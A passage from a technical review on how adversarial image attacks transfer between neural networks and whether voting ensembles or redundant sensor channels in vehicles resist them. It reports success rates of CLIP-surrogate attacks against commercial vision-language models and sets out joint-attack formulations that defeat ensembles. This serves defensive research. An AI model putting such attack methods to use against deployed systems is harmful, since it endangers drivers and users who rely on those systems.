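GPT-4o and similar systems are vision-language models, which receive a picture and a question and answer in text. They usually contain an image encoder, a network that converts the picture into numbers for the language model. Companies keep the encoders in their commercial models secret, but anyone can download the encoders of CLIP, a model trained on captioned internet images. An attacker can alter a picture until a CLIP encoder misreads it, then submit the picture to a commercial model.

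Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, used 100 pictures and three CLIP encoders to try to make each model describe something that wasn't there, such as a baseball player in a picture of a monkey. A language model judged whether the answer was wrong and whether it matched the chosen description. The table gives their success rates at two limits on how much each colour value could change.

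| Target | Any wrong description, limit 8 | Chosen description, limit 8 | Any wrong description, limit 16 | Chosen description, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 61% | 20% | 97% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | 37% | 8% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 25% | 3% | 67% | 26% |

With only 100 pictures, each figure could be off by up to ten percentage points. The higher rates at the larger limit are also partly due to longer runs, of 300 steps instead of 100. Results varied by method too. At the larger limit, the 2025 method M-Attack got GPT-4o to give the chosen description 47% of the time, while an older method never did.

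Zhang and colleagues also attacked newer models, again using three CLIP encoders. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave any description that didn't fit the picture. The success rate was 80.0% against GPT-4o, 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% against GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, was no harder to fool than GPT-4o. They again used a language model to judge whether each description fitted. When they compared four such judges on 100 examples, pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time. That is good enough to trust the high success rates, but not differences of a few percentage points.

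The commercial models may contain encoders much like CLIP, which would explain these results. On open models, where the encoder is known, the attack clearly works better when the surrogate is similar to that encoder. LLaVA uses a large CLIP encoder, and when Zhang and colleagues computed the attack on that same encoder, it succeeded 55.4% of the time. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder as the surrogate, 34.2% with SigLIP, another encoder trained on captioned images, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Some of that last figure may be ordinary error, since the study doesn't report how often the judge rejected LLaVA's descriptions of unaltered images.

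But a shared encoder is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high success rate. The attack computed on the large CLIP encoder also succeeded 33% to 41% of the time against four open models with other encoders. OpenFlamingo, which shares LLaVA's encoder, failed on 99.8% of the pictures, so the rest of the model makes a big difference.

Nobody outside the companies knows which encoders the commercial models use, so it remains open whether the attack carries over because they share an encoder with the surrogate. Some evidence points against this. With a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, even at the limit of 16. Success rates were much higher when the attack combined three encoders and randomly varied the picture during the search, which suggests that it exploits weaknesses common to many encoders rather than a match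 with one.

### Where attacks fail to transfer

Many attacks do not transfer well. Yu and colleagues tested models that match pictures with captions, and counted an attack as successful when the correct caption was no longer ranked first. A standard attack computed on the transformer version of CLIP succeeded 13.5% of the time against the convolutional version, but only 3.3% of the time against ALBEF, a model that combines pictures and text in a different way. Their own method succeeded 61.5% of the time against ALBEF, but it also replaces a word in the caption, and an attack on a car's camera has no equivalent step.

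The benchmark includes RFCoA, a method designed mainly for physical attacks and so closer to the situation on a road. It produced the attacker's chosen answer on more than 98% of pictures for three convolutional networks, but on 5.9% for the fourth and at most 10.6% for any transformer. An alteration that has to survive printing, distance and changing light is probably harder to make work on unfamiliar networks.

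An attack's failure to carry over is less reassuring when the attack method was weak. The basic attack had a 7.5% success rate against the transformer, but better methods raised it to 90.6% with the same surrogate and the same limit. A low rate measured with an old method is therefore weak evidence that a change of architecture protects. Claude 3.5's lower rates are better evidence of resistance, because it withstood the same altered pictures better than the other two models did. But engineers can't tell what to copy without knowing its encoder.

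The most direct evidence on vehicles comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 study that took published attacks using altered signs and tried them on the sign-recognition systems in commercial cars. Earlier researchers had mostly tested these attacks on academic models. At least one attack worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most didn't carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected from earlier publications.

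One likely reason, according to the researchers, is that many commercial systems keep a recognised stop sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attacker must therefore prevent recognition during the whole approach. Suppose an altered sign goes unrecognised in 95% of camera images, and the car takes 30 images as it approaches. If the results were independent, the sign would stay hidden throughout the approach only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the time. Successive images resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be higher, but still below the 95% measured on single images.

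The same memory makes it easier for an attacker to create a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fools the system in only 5% of images, and one recognition is enough, the chance of at least one recognition in 30 images is about 79% under the same assumption. The success rate per image can therefore be too high for attacks that hide a sign and too low for attacks that fake one. For a vehicle, the relevant measure is the success rate over one complete drive past the sign.

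This study is good evidence that published attacks on academic models are a poor guide to what happens in a real car. It is weaker evidence that diversity between networks protects against attacks, because the attacks may have failed due to the cars' memory for signs rather than differences between the commercial and academic networks. That memory would protect a car with a single camera network just as well. The attacks also predate the study's findings about memory, so later ones may take it into account.

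### Two channels in one vehicle

For two camera networks in one car, the useful figure is the second network's failure rate on inputs that already fool the first. If an attack fools the first channel with probability a, and the second fails on a share t of those successes, then

P(both fail) = a × t.

Even 10% transfer, which a researcher might call poor, can undermine step 3. If a = 90% and t = 10%, both channels fail on 9% of attempts. An engineer who assumes that the second channel treats altered inputs like ordinary ones would replace t with that channel's ordinary miss rate, one in a thousand, and get 0.09%, which is a hundred times too low.

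Published tables rarely give t for a pair of targets. They usually list how often an attack computed on some outside surrogate fools each target separately. If the attack fools each of two channels on 60% of pictures, both could fail together on anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. Separate rates narrow this range enough only when at least one of them is close to 0% or 100%. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, OPS fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of the pictures and the transformer on 90.6% of the same set, so at least 89.4% must have fooled both. The two networks have very different architectures, and neither was used to compute the attack. But they may have given different wrong answers, which a comparison of labels could detect.

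Transfer also depends on direction. With SA-AET, an older method that Yu and colleagues reran, attacks computed on ALBEF succeeded 55.8% of the time against CLIP's transformer, but only 36.4% in the other direction. An attacker who knows both channels can start from whichever gives the better result. An attacker can also try many alterations on several downloaded networks and use only those that fool most of them, which should succeed more often than the average rates in the tables.

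Other differences make these rates a poor estimate of the danger on a road. Nearly all of them come from changes to individual pixels, which a roadside attacker cannot make. They count harmless confusions along with dangerous ones, and they come from networks that name or describe pictures rather than detect obstacles. Both networks also receive exactly the same altered file, whereas two cameras in a car see an object from slightly different positions and through different lenses.

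A low transfer rate does not establish that two channels are safe together, because it covers only attacks computed without regard to the second channel. An attacker may instead optimize against both at once. None of these figures apply to a camera paired with a lidar, because changing pixel colours does not alter a point cloud. An attack can reach both sensors only through something physically present in the scene.

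## Why attacks carry over

Transfer rates describe only the networks that researchers tested. To judge a different pair of channels, a manufacturer has to know why attacks carry over. A geometric explanation is that the same small changes to a picture push both networks towards a mistake. Another explanation is that networks learn the same faint patterns from their training data. A third is that large networks trained on much the same data represent pictures in similar ways. These explanations are compatible, since shared patterns would also produce similar geometry, but they suggest different remedies.

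### Gradients that point the same way

Attackers compute most adversarial examples from the surrogate's loss, a number that is low when the network confidently gives the right answer and rises as it moves towards a wrong one. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would rise with a small increase in each colour value. Its direction is the combination of changes that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The simplest attack moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If ε is small, then approximately

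rise in the target's loss = ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two networks' gradients at that picture. Researchers call the cosine the gradient alignment. At 0°, the attack works as well as one computed on the target itself. At 60° it has half the effect, and an attacker who may change the picture twice as much can make up the difference. At 90° it has no effect.

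For pictures with thousands of colour values, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) gives an expected angle of about 89° for pictures with 3,072 values. An average angle of 70° between two networks' gradients is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) add a third factor to gradient alignment and the length of the target's gradient. This factor is the variance of the surrogate's loss, or how much its loss surface would change if it were trained on different data. A complex surrogate's loss surface can have many local peaks, and the attack may settle on one that no other network shares. In tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, simpler surrogates typically produced attacks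 that transferred better.

Gradient alignment alone can't explain why attacks transfer better from one model to another than in reverse, because the angle between two gradients is the same both ways. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, found that adversarial examples computed on VGG-16 transferred readily to Inception-v2, but much less well in reverse. Differences in gradient length or in the surrogate's variance could account for this, as could the study's inclusion of attempts that had failed on the surrogate in its transfer rates.

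An attack can work in many directions besides the gradient's. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular changes would each fool a network on the same picture. If a fraction a of the best attack's effect is enough to fool the network, up to 1/a² perpendicular directions work, or 44 for a = 0.15. For two simple networks that read handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of such directions fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions and only two transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

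These attacks could change the picture more than those in the previous section. Their limit, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, is about 18% of the range from black to white, compared with 6% for a limit of 16 out of 255. *PubDef* (2023) also suggests that attacks share directions. Among 264 adversarial examples made from one test picture, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation.

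Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a digit has to move before a network classifies it differently. In the direction of the attack, the average distance was 1.64, and a second network's classification changed within 0.32 of that point. If the second network had trained on adversarial examples, the gap was 0.63. The attacks moved digits a distance of 5, well past both networks' boundaries. The boundaries were also close together in random directions, so the similarity isn't limited to the directions attackers choose.

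### What gradient alignment guarantees

Aligned gradients make transfer likely, but how likely depends on how quickly the gradients change as the picture moves. Yang and colleagues, in *TRS* (2021), derived limits on the probability of targeted transfer. They count a transfer when both networks classify the original picture correctly and both give the attacker's chosen answer for the altered one. The lower bound is

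P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] × √(2 − 2S_min)

and the upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB[1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)] − βε²).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F, G | The surrogate and the target |
| ε | The greatest distance the attacker may move the picture |
| α | The highest share of attempts that fail on the surrogate |
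| η_F, η_G | Each network's error rate on unaltered pictures |
| ξ_F, ξ_G | Each network's average loss on unaltered pictures |
| S_min, S_max | The smallest and largest cosine between the two gradients, over all inputs and answers |
| β | The most that either gradient can change per unit of distance (a small β means a smooth network) |
| B | The greatest length of either gradient |
| ℓ_min | The smallest loss that either network assigns to the chosen answer on any unaltered input |
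| c_F, c_G | The lowest loss of any answer after the attack, minus the loss of the chosen answer before it, plus (for F) or minus (for G) βε²/2, all divided by the gradient's length; c_F is the largest such value over all inputs, c_G the smallest |

The lower bound is informative only if it is above zero, which requires closely aligned gradients. In a favourable case, the attack always succeeds on the surrogate, neither network makes ordinary errors, c_F = −ε and c_G = 0. The bound then simplifies to 1 − √(2 − 2S_min). An S_min of 0.98 guarantees transfer on at least 80% of pictures, and 0.9 guarantees it on at least 55%, but at 0.5 the bound is zero. Because S_min is the smallest cosine over all inputs, a single input on which the gradients disagree can make the bound useless.

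The upper bound matters more for redundancy because it would limit how often attacks transfer. It holds only if the denominator is positive and is informative only if the result is below one. Suppose ℓ_min = 4, the two average losses add up to 0.2, εB = 2 and βε² = 0.1. If the gradients are perpendicular everywhere, at most 41% of attacks transfer. If they are parallel at even one input, the denominator is negative and there is no bound. Even with perpendicular gradients, there is no bound if the networks are less smooth, with βε² = 1. Taken literally, the definition of ℓ_min also covers real pictures of the chosen category, for which a good network's loss is close to zero. The bound can therefore apply only to a set of inputs that excludes such pictures.

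Perpendicular gradients aren't enough without smoothness, because a gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to a given picture. Yang and colleagues note that two networks' decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. In their experiments, attacks still transferred between networks trained with GAL, an older method that penalises similar gradients but not a lack of smoothness. Groups of networks trained on handwritten digits for low gradient similarity alone classified none correctly under a strong white-box attack, while those also trained for smoothness classified 93% correctly. But smoothness also makes each network harder to fool by itself, so not all of that gain comes from reduced transfer.

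### Useful patterns that people can't see

Separately trained networks might have similar gradients because they learn the same patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that isn't robust is called a non-robust feature.

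For example, a faint pixel texture might be slightly more common on stop signs than on other signs, with an average of 0.3. If small changes to the pixels can shift this feature by 0.5, an attacker can push the average down to −0.2, and the texture then points to the wrong answer. If the octagonal outline has an average of 0.8 and the same changes can shift it by only 0.1, the outline remains useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because it doesn't account for an attacker.

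Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features by training networks on pictures with deliberately wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training picture, they picked a wrong category by a fixed rule, for example "cat" for every dog.
3. They altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as that category. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
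4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and their wrong labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and about 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network got 64.4% right and the normally trained one got 96.6%. If the new network had learned from the visible dogs in its training pictures, it would have called every dog in the test a cat. Its correct answers must therefore come from the patterns introduced in step 3, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

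When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong categories at random, the scores were higher, at 63.3% and 87.9%. But that version is weaker evidence because, according to a finding by Goh that they cite, visible features can still carry a little information about the new labels. With the fixed rule, visible features can only lower the score.

Non-robust features may explain transfer simply. If two networks rely on the same non-robust feature, an alteration that reverses it misleads both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled set made with ResNet-50. The architectures that then classified ordinary photographs more accurately were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often when they were trained normally. The explanation predicts this result, but five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50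 might do well on the relabelled set and be easy to fool for some other reason.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the data alone was enough to produce an attack on several kinds of model. They shifted pictures of the digits 3 and 7 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which they could calculate without any network. This lowered a simple network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

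In the other experiment, they started with a linear and a quadratic model whose adversarial examples transferred at a rate above 60%. They then added to the digits a two-pixel signal that only the quadratic model could use. Once the quadratic model relied on this signal, neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other, although small changes to the input still fooled each of them. Two accurate but fragile models therefore don't have to share weaknesses if they rely on different features.

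Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and can't be used to train a good classifier. This fits their account of transfer, but it also means a network without non-robust features could still be open to attack.

BenShmuel's result is harder to reconcile with learned features. Two networks with different random starting values learned to tell cats from dogs, using different pictures at each step. Their attack directions were almost perpendicular before training, but after one step the average angle between them was below 40°, although both networks still did no better than guessing. BenShmuel suggests that the first training steps push the weights of both networks in similar directions, whatever the networks go on to learn. But the measurement treats an angle of 140° as 40°, so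 it doesn't show whether the attack directions agree or oppose each other. If they oppose each other, an attack on one network would help the other. Both networks also drew their pictures from the same collection, so even one step might have taught them a crude average difference between cats and dogs.

### Shared training data and similar representations

A network's representation of a picture is the set of numbers in its inner layers, which it uses to compute its output. If large networks trained on similar data converge on similar representations, an alteration to a picture that disturbs one network should disturb the others, even if different companies built them. Transfer between separately built networks should then increase as the networks improve.

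Models can share adversarial examples even if they were trained on different images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two simple classifiers trained on different subsets of the same handwritten digits. They learned similar weights, so they will have similar adversarial examples. Two manufacturers may therefore gain little protection from training on separate recordings of similar roads.

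Recent measurements on models that match pictures with captions indicate that only part of an attack is common to different models. Yu and colleagues used the transformer version of CLIP to compute alterations from a real photograph, from random noise, and from the average of all the pictures in a data set, then added each one to the real photograph. All three kinds fooled that version of CLIP. Against ALBEF and TCL, which combine pictures and text differently, the alterations computed from noise or the average picture lost more of their effect than those computed from the photograph. These alterations kept more of their effect against the convolutional version of CLIP, and the gradient alignments followed the same pattern. Part of the attack direction therefore seems to depend on the picture's content and carry over widely, while another part works mainly within a family of models.

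The two versions of CLIP have different architectures, but they learned from the same captioned pictures by the same method, and either the data or the method could explain their similarity. Architecture also matters when the task is the same: in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic attack transferred better from ResNet-50 to other convolutional networks than to transformers. None of these comparisons varies only the overlap in training data, so the case for convergence is weaker than the case for shared features. A direct test would be to train one architecture on collections with different amounts of overlap, then measure how similar the representations are and how often attacks transfer.

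### Fooled by the same picture into different errors

Two networks can both misclassify an altered picture without giving the same wrong answer. This may be why Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks transferred so much better than their targeted ones. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review, the same researchers also found that different networks' decision boundaries line up well. The boundary around "stop sign" may therefore be in a similar place in two networks, but with different classes beyond it, such as "speed limit" in one and "no entry" in the other. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), another review, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all.

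Newer targeted attacks transfer between networks, as the benchmark in the previous section showed, so a manufacturer can't count on two networks making different errors. A low transfer rate for targeted attacks doesn't prove that the errors differ either, because an untargeted attack could lead both networks to the same wrong answer even if the attacker didn't choose it. Researchers would have to count matching wrong answers to find out how often this happens.

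A system that compares its channels' outputs can detect an attack that fools them all if they make different errors. Suppose an attack fools both sign-recognition networks on 40% of attempts, and they give the same wrong answer in a quarter of those cases. The comparison then misses the attack on 10% of attempts and detects a disagreement on the 30% where both networks are wrong in different ways. But the car still can't determine from the disagreement which sign is really there, and if it responds by slowing down, an attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic has succeeded. In obstacle detection, there is only one wrong answer, so two fooled channels always agree and the comparison misses the attack.

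### Networks that read the same sensor or different ones

Under all three explanations, attacks should normally transfer between two networks that read the same camera. In the geometric explanation, transfer depends on the alignment and smoothness of the two networks. Engineers can measure these on road scenes but can't infer them from the fact that separate teams built the networks. If shared features are the cause, a new architecture or a separate data set helps only as far as it makes the second network learn different patterns. Removing non-robust features from the training data could help both networks. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that mainly kept the features used by an attack-resistant network, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way resisted attacks considerably better. If representations are converging, using two suppliers will give less protection as both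 adopt large networks trained on similar images.

A camera network and a lidar network read different data, so changing one sensor's data has no effect on the other network's loss. If pixels and points are treated as one long input, the two gradients are exactly perpendicular everywhere, so gradients changing direction as the image changes isn't a problem here. Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two models are trained on independent parts of the input, and an attack aimed specifically at one would not transfer to the other. The feature explanation also predicts no transfer, because a faint texture in the image has no counterpart in the laser echoes. This would hold even if the networks had similar representations, since an alteration has to enter a sensor's data before it can disturb that sensor's network.

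However, this applies only to an attacker who changes the sensor data directly. A roadside attacker changes an object that both sensors observe. Paint may affect mainly the camera, but the object's shape affects both the image and the point cloud. If the two networks' gradients are taken with respect to a description of the object rather than the sensor data, they no longer have to be perpendicular, and one change of shape could raise both networks' losses.

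Even where the gradients are perpendicular, an attacker who knows both channels can attack them at the same time. In the experiment with the two-pixel signal, an attacker could fool both models by making the changes for each in the same image.

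## Attacks aimed at a whole voting group

Step 4 of the argument is that an attacker must solve a separate problem for each channel they want to defeat. Transfer rates don't test this, because in a joint attack the attacker optimizes against all the channels from the start. If one search can find an input that defeats them all, step 4 is false, even if attacks rarely transfer between the channels.

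*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested both approaches on three detectors, programs that try to recognise adversarial examples before a classifier acts on them. Altered pictures that escaped the detector designed by Feinman and colleagues escaped the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. But an attack computed against the classifier and all three detectors together could still defeat the whole group. This took a change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. These figures are the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. People can't see a change of either size.

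### One search for all the channels

Let s_i(x) be the margin of channel i on input x, a number that is positive while the channel is right and negative once it is dangerously wrong. For an obstacle detector, the margin could be the confidence score minus the threshold. If the car reacts to an obstacle that any one channel reports, the attacker has to make all of them wrong, and so looks for an input x′ in the feasible set that achieves

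max_i s_i(x′) < 0.

The largest margin belongs to the channel that is hardest to fool, so once it is negative, every channel is wrong. Against a majority vote of N channels, with N odd, the attacker needs only m = (N + 1)/2 wrong channels. With the margins sorted from smallest to largest, the condition is

s_(m)(x′) < 0.

If three channels have margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, an attacker facing a majority vote only has to beat the first two, and can ignore the channel with the margin of 3 unless the attack needs to defeat all three.

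Most attacks follow a gradient, and a hard vote doesn't provide one. The voter only counts answers, so its output stays the same while a channel's margin falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The attacker therefore searches with a smooth substitute for the vote and then checks the result against the real vote. He and colleagues minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c × Σ_j J(F_j(x′), y*),

where the first term measures how far the picture has moved, and J is a penalty that shrinks as network F_j comes closer to the attacker's chosen answer y*. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack.

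A plain sum of margins can mislead the attacker's search for a low total. Margins of −10, 2 and 2 add up to −6, a lower total than the −3 from margins of −1, −1 and −1, although the first set fools one channel and the second fools all three. Replacing each margin with max(0, s_i) fixes this, because a channel that is already wrong then adds nothing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many tests of defences had used a poor measure of progress, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack. They also describe how an attacker can handle a step that has no useful gradient by running the real step to compute the output and using a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient.

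### How much further the attacker has to go

Linear classifiers can illustrate how much an input must change to fool several models at once. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Its decision boundary is flat, and its gradient points in the same direction everywhere. Suppose two such classifiers both label an image correctly, and the image is at a distance of 1 from each classifier's boundary.

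Let φ again be the angle between the gradients. An attacker who moves straight towards one boundary gets only cos φ closer to the other per unit moved, so crossing both takes a distance of 1/cos φ. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding relation for linear models in general. A joint attacker moves halfway between the two gradients, at an angle of φ/2 to each, and crosses both boundaries after a distance of 1/cos(φ/2).

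| Angle between the gradients | Distance needed to defeat both when aiming at one | Distance needed to defeat both when aiming at both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 2 | 1.15 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | No distance is enough | √2, or about 1.41 |
| 120° | No distance is enough | 2 |
| 180° (opposite) | No distance is enough | No distance is enough |

At 90°, an attack on one classifier never transfers to the other, so the pair would get a perfect score on a transfer test. But a joint attack still fools both classifiers with a change only 41% larger than the one needed to fool a single classifier.

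Redundancy protects completely only in the last row. Suppose x is the brightness of a picture, one network misses pedestrians when x is below −1, and the other misses them when x is above 1. An attacker starting at x = 0 can defeat either network by changing x by just over 1. But the failure regions are disjoint, so no change to the picture, however large, defeats both networks at once. This is the ideal pair that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

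Fooling N classifiers with mutually orthogonal gradients requires a change √N times as large as fooling one. The change is about 3.2 times as large for ten classifiers and about 7.1 times as large for a majority of 101. Protection would grow much faster if the channels failed independently. If an attack of a given size fools each channel on half of all pictures, multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of about one in a thousand of fooling all ten. But if the same half of the pictures lies close to all ten decision boundaries, an attacker who can change a picture 3.2 times as much defeats all ten channels on at least that half.

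An orthogonal channel therefore has some value, because it stops attackers who can reach one boundary but not both. How much it helps depends on what the attacker can change, which multiplying failure rates does not account for.

An experiment by He and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much more an attacker must change a picture to fool a group of real networks, which have curved boundaries. The defence combined one network that recognised all ten handwritten digits with twenty specialists that each recognised only some of them. For the system to accept an attacker's chosen digit with full confidence, the general network and the ten specialists that cover that digit must all agree on it. The joint attack achieved this for every picture tried, with an average change of 2.50, about 1.8 times the 1.38 needed for an ordinary classifier. Eleven orthogonal linear classifiers with equal margins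 would require 3.3 times the change needed for one. The true increase in the experiment may be less than 1.8 times, because the figure of 1.38 seems to come from an attack that counted any wrong digit as a success.

### The record of ensembles as defences

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer. Researchers have often proposed ensembles as a defence, reasoning that each member will catch what the others miss. *ATHENA* (2020), for example, trains many networks on differently transformed copies of the data and combines their outputs by majority vote or other methods. Its designers found it hard to pick two or three transformations that worked against every attack, so they added more.

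The results of such proposals depend heavily on whether the tester's attack takes the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The paper also recommends trying several attacks on each picture and counting the defence as beaten on that picture if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each fool a system on a different half of the pictures, reporting them separately makes the system look 50% secure, even though every picture can be attacked successfully.

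Feature squeezing is a defence that runs one classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Its designers, Xu and colleagues, reported 99.74% accuracy in separating altered from ordinary pictures. Warren He and colleagues then computed attacks against the whole system, using up to 100 pictures from each of two data sets. For every picture, they found an alteration that fooled the classifier without triggering the alarm.

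On handwritten digits, defeating the combination required 23% more change to the image than defeating colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, it required less change, 0.60 compared with 0.95. An image that defeats the combination should normally defeat colour reduction too, so the earlier search that gave 0.95 probably missed better solutions. The smallest change a search finds is only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs.

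By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences were testing them with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, including three ensembles (Ensemble Diversity, Error Correcting Codes and EMPIR). The new attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and for most of the thirteen they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. Twelve of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness needs a stronger test, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

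*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes feeding noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions into one network and taking a separate prediction from each of several layers. A voting rule called CrossMax rescales the predictions so that no single layer or category dominates, then gives each category its third-highest score among the layers, so one or two fooled layers should not be able to force a wrong answer. The claimed accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories instead of ten.

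In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system with its published code. Its accuracy was 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that the designers had used. The table shows the results as Zhang and colleagues improved the attack, which could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. They tested 100 pictures and averaged ten runs.

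| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Step-by-step attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and another for each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

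The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the vote with an average. The attackers computed altered pictures on the averaged version, and these often fooled the real system too. CrossMax had made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the designers' attacks missed examples that existed. Of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the system classifies correctly without an attack, AutoAttack fooled it on roughly 30% and the final attack on roughly 88%.

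In the first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues, a bug let the attack change pictures up to ten times as much as the rules allowed. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. To prevent a repeat, Zhang's team now saves the altered pictures to disk and checks them with a separate program.

The members of this ensemble all share one network, so it should be easier to defeat than a group of separately trained networks. But joint attacks also defeated the separate networks in the other cases, such as the digit specialists.

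### Voting on road signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Gao, Wen and Machida trained three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same set of road-sign photographs. Their preferred method adds up the probabilities the networks give to each sign, with more weight for networks that make fewer dangerous errors, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. Under a standard step-by-step attack, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 46.9%, while the weighted vote's fell from 98.4% to 62.2%.

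However, AlexNet is the weakest of the three networks, and VGG16 scored 56.8% under attack. Even a five-point lead over VGG16 probably overstates the benefit of voting. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler weighted vote that uses only each network's final answer. EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the weight in their first experiment, enough to decide every such vote. In the attack experiment, this vote and EfficientNetB0 got identical results on unaltered pictures. They should also have matched on altered pictures, but the vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.5%.

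The likely reason is that the vote and the single networks faced different altered pictures. If so, EfficientNetB0 would have scored 60.7% on the pictures used for the vote, and the preferred method improved on it by only 1.5 percentage points. The method also reduced dangerous confusions from 62 to 48, out of about 6,300 pictures. The benefit is real but much smaller than the comparison with AlexNet suggests.

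Gao and colleagues don't specify which network they used to compute the attack, and they describe no attack on the vote itself. Allowing larger changes lowered the accuracy of each individual network by four to six points, but the preferred vote's accuracy stayed at 62.2%. Larger changes should have made an attack aimed at the vote more effective, so the experiment seems to measure how well the vote withstands attacks that weren't aimed at it.

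deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a stricter kind of vote, which they take from distributed computing. There, a group of 3f + 1 computers can reach a correct decision even if f of them fail in arbitrary or malicious ways. To tolerate one faulty AI module, a car would run four and act only when three agree. But the guarantee takes the number of faulty modules as given, and all four modules receive the same input. An attacker whose altered input fools two of them prevents agreement, and one who fools three in the same way gets the wrong action approved.

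deVadoss and Artzt give a driving example in which four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. They intend this to show how voting corrects a single faulty module. But if an attacker has made a person look like a bag to four of the modules, the same vote overrules the only correct one. They propose building the modules differently so that they don't fail alike, but then the argument depends on the independence it was meant to secure.

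### A theorem about large groups

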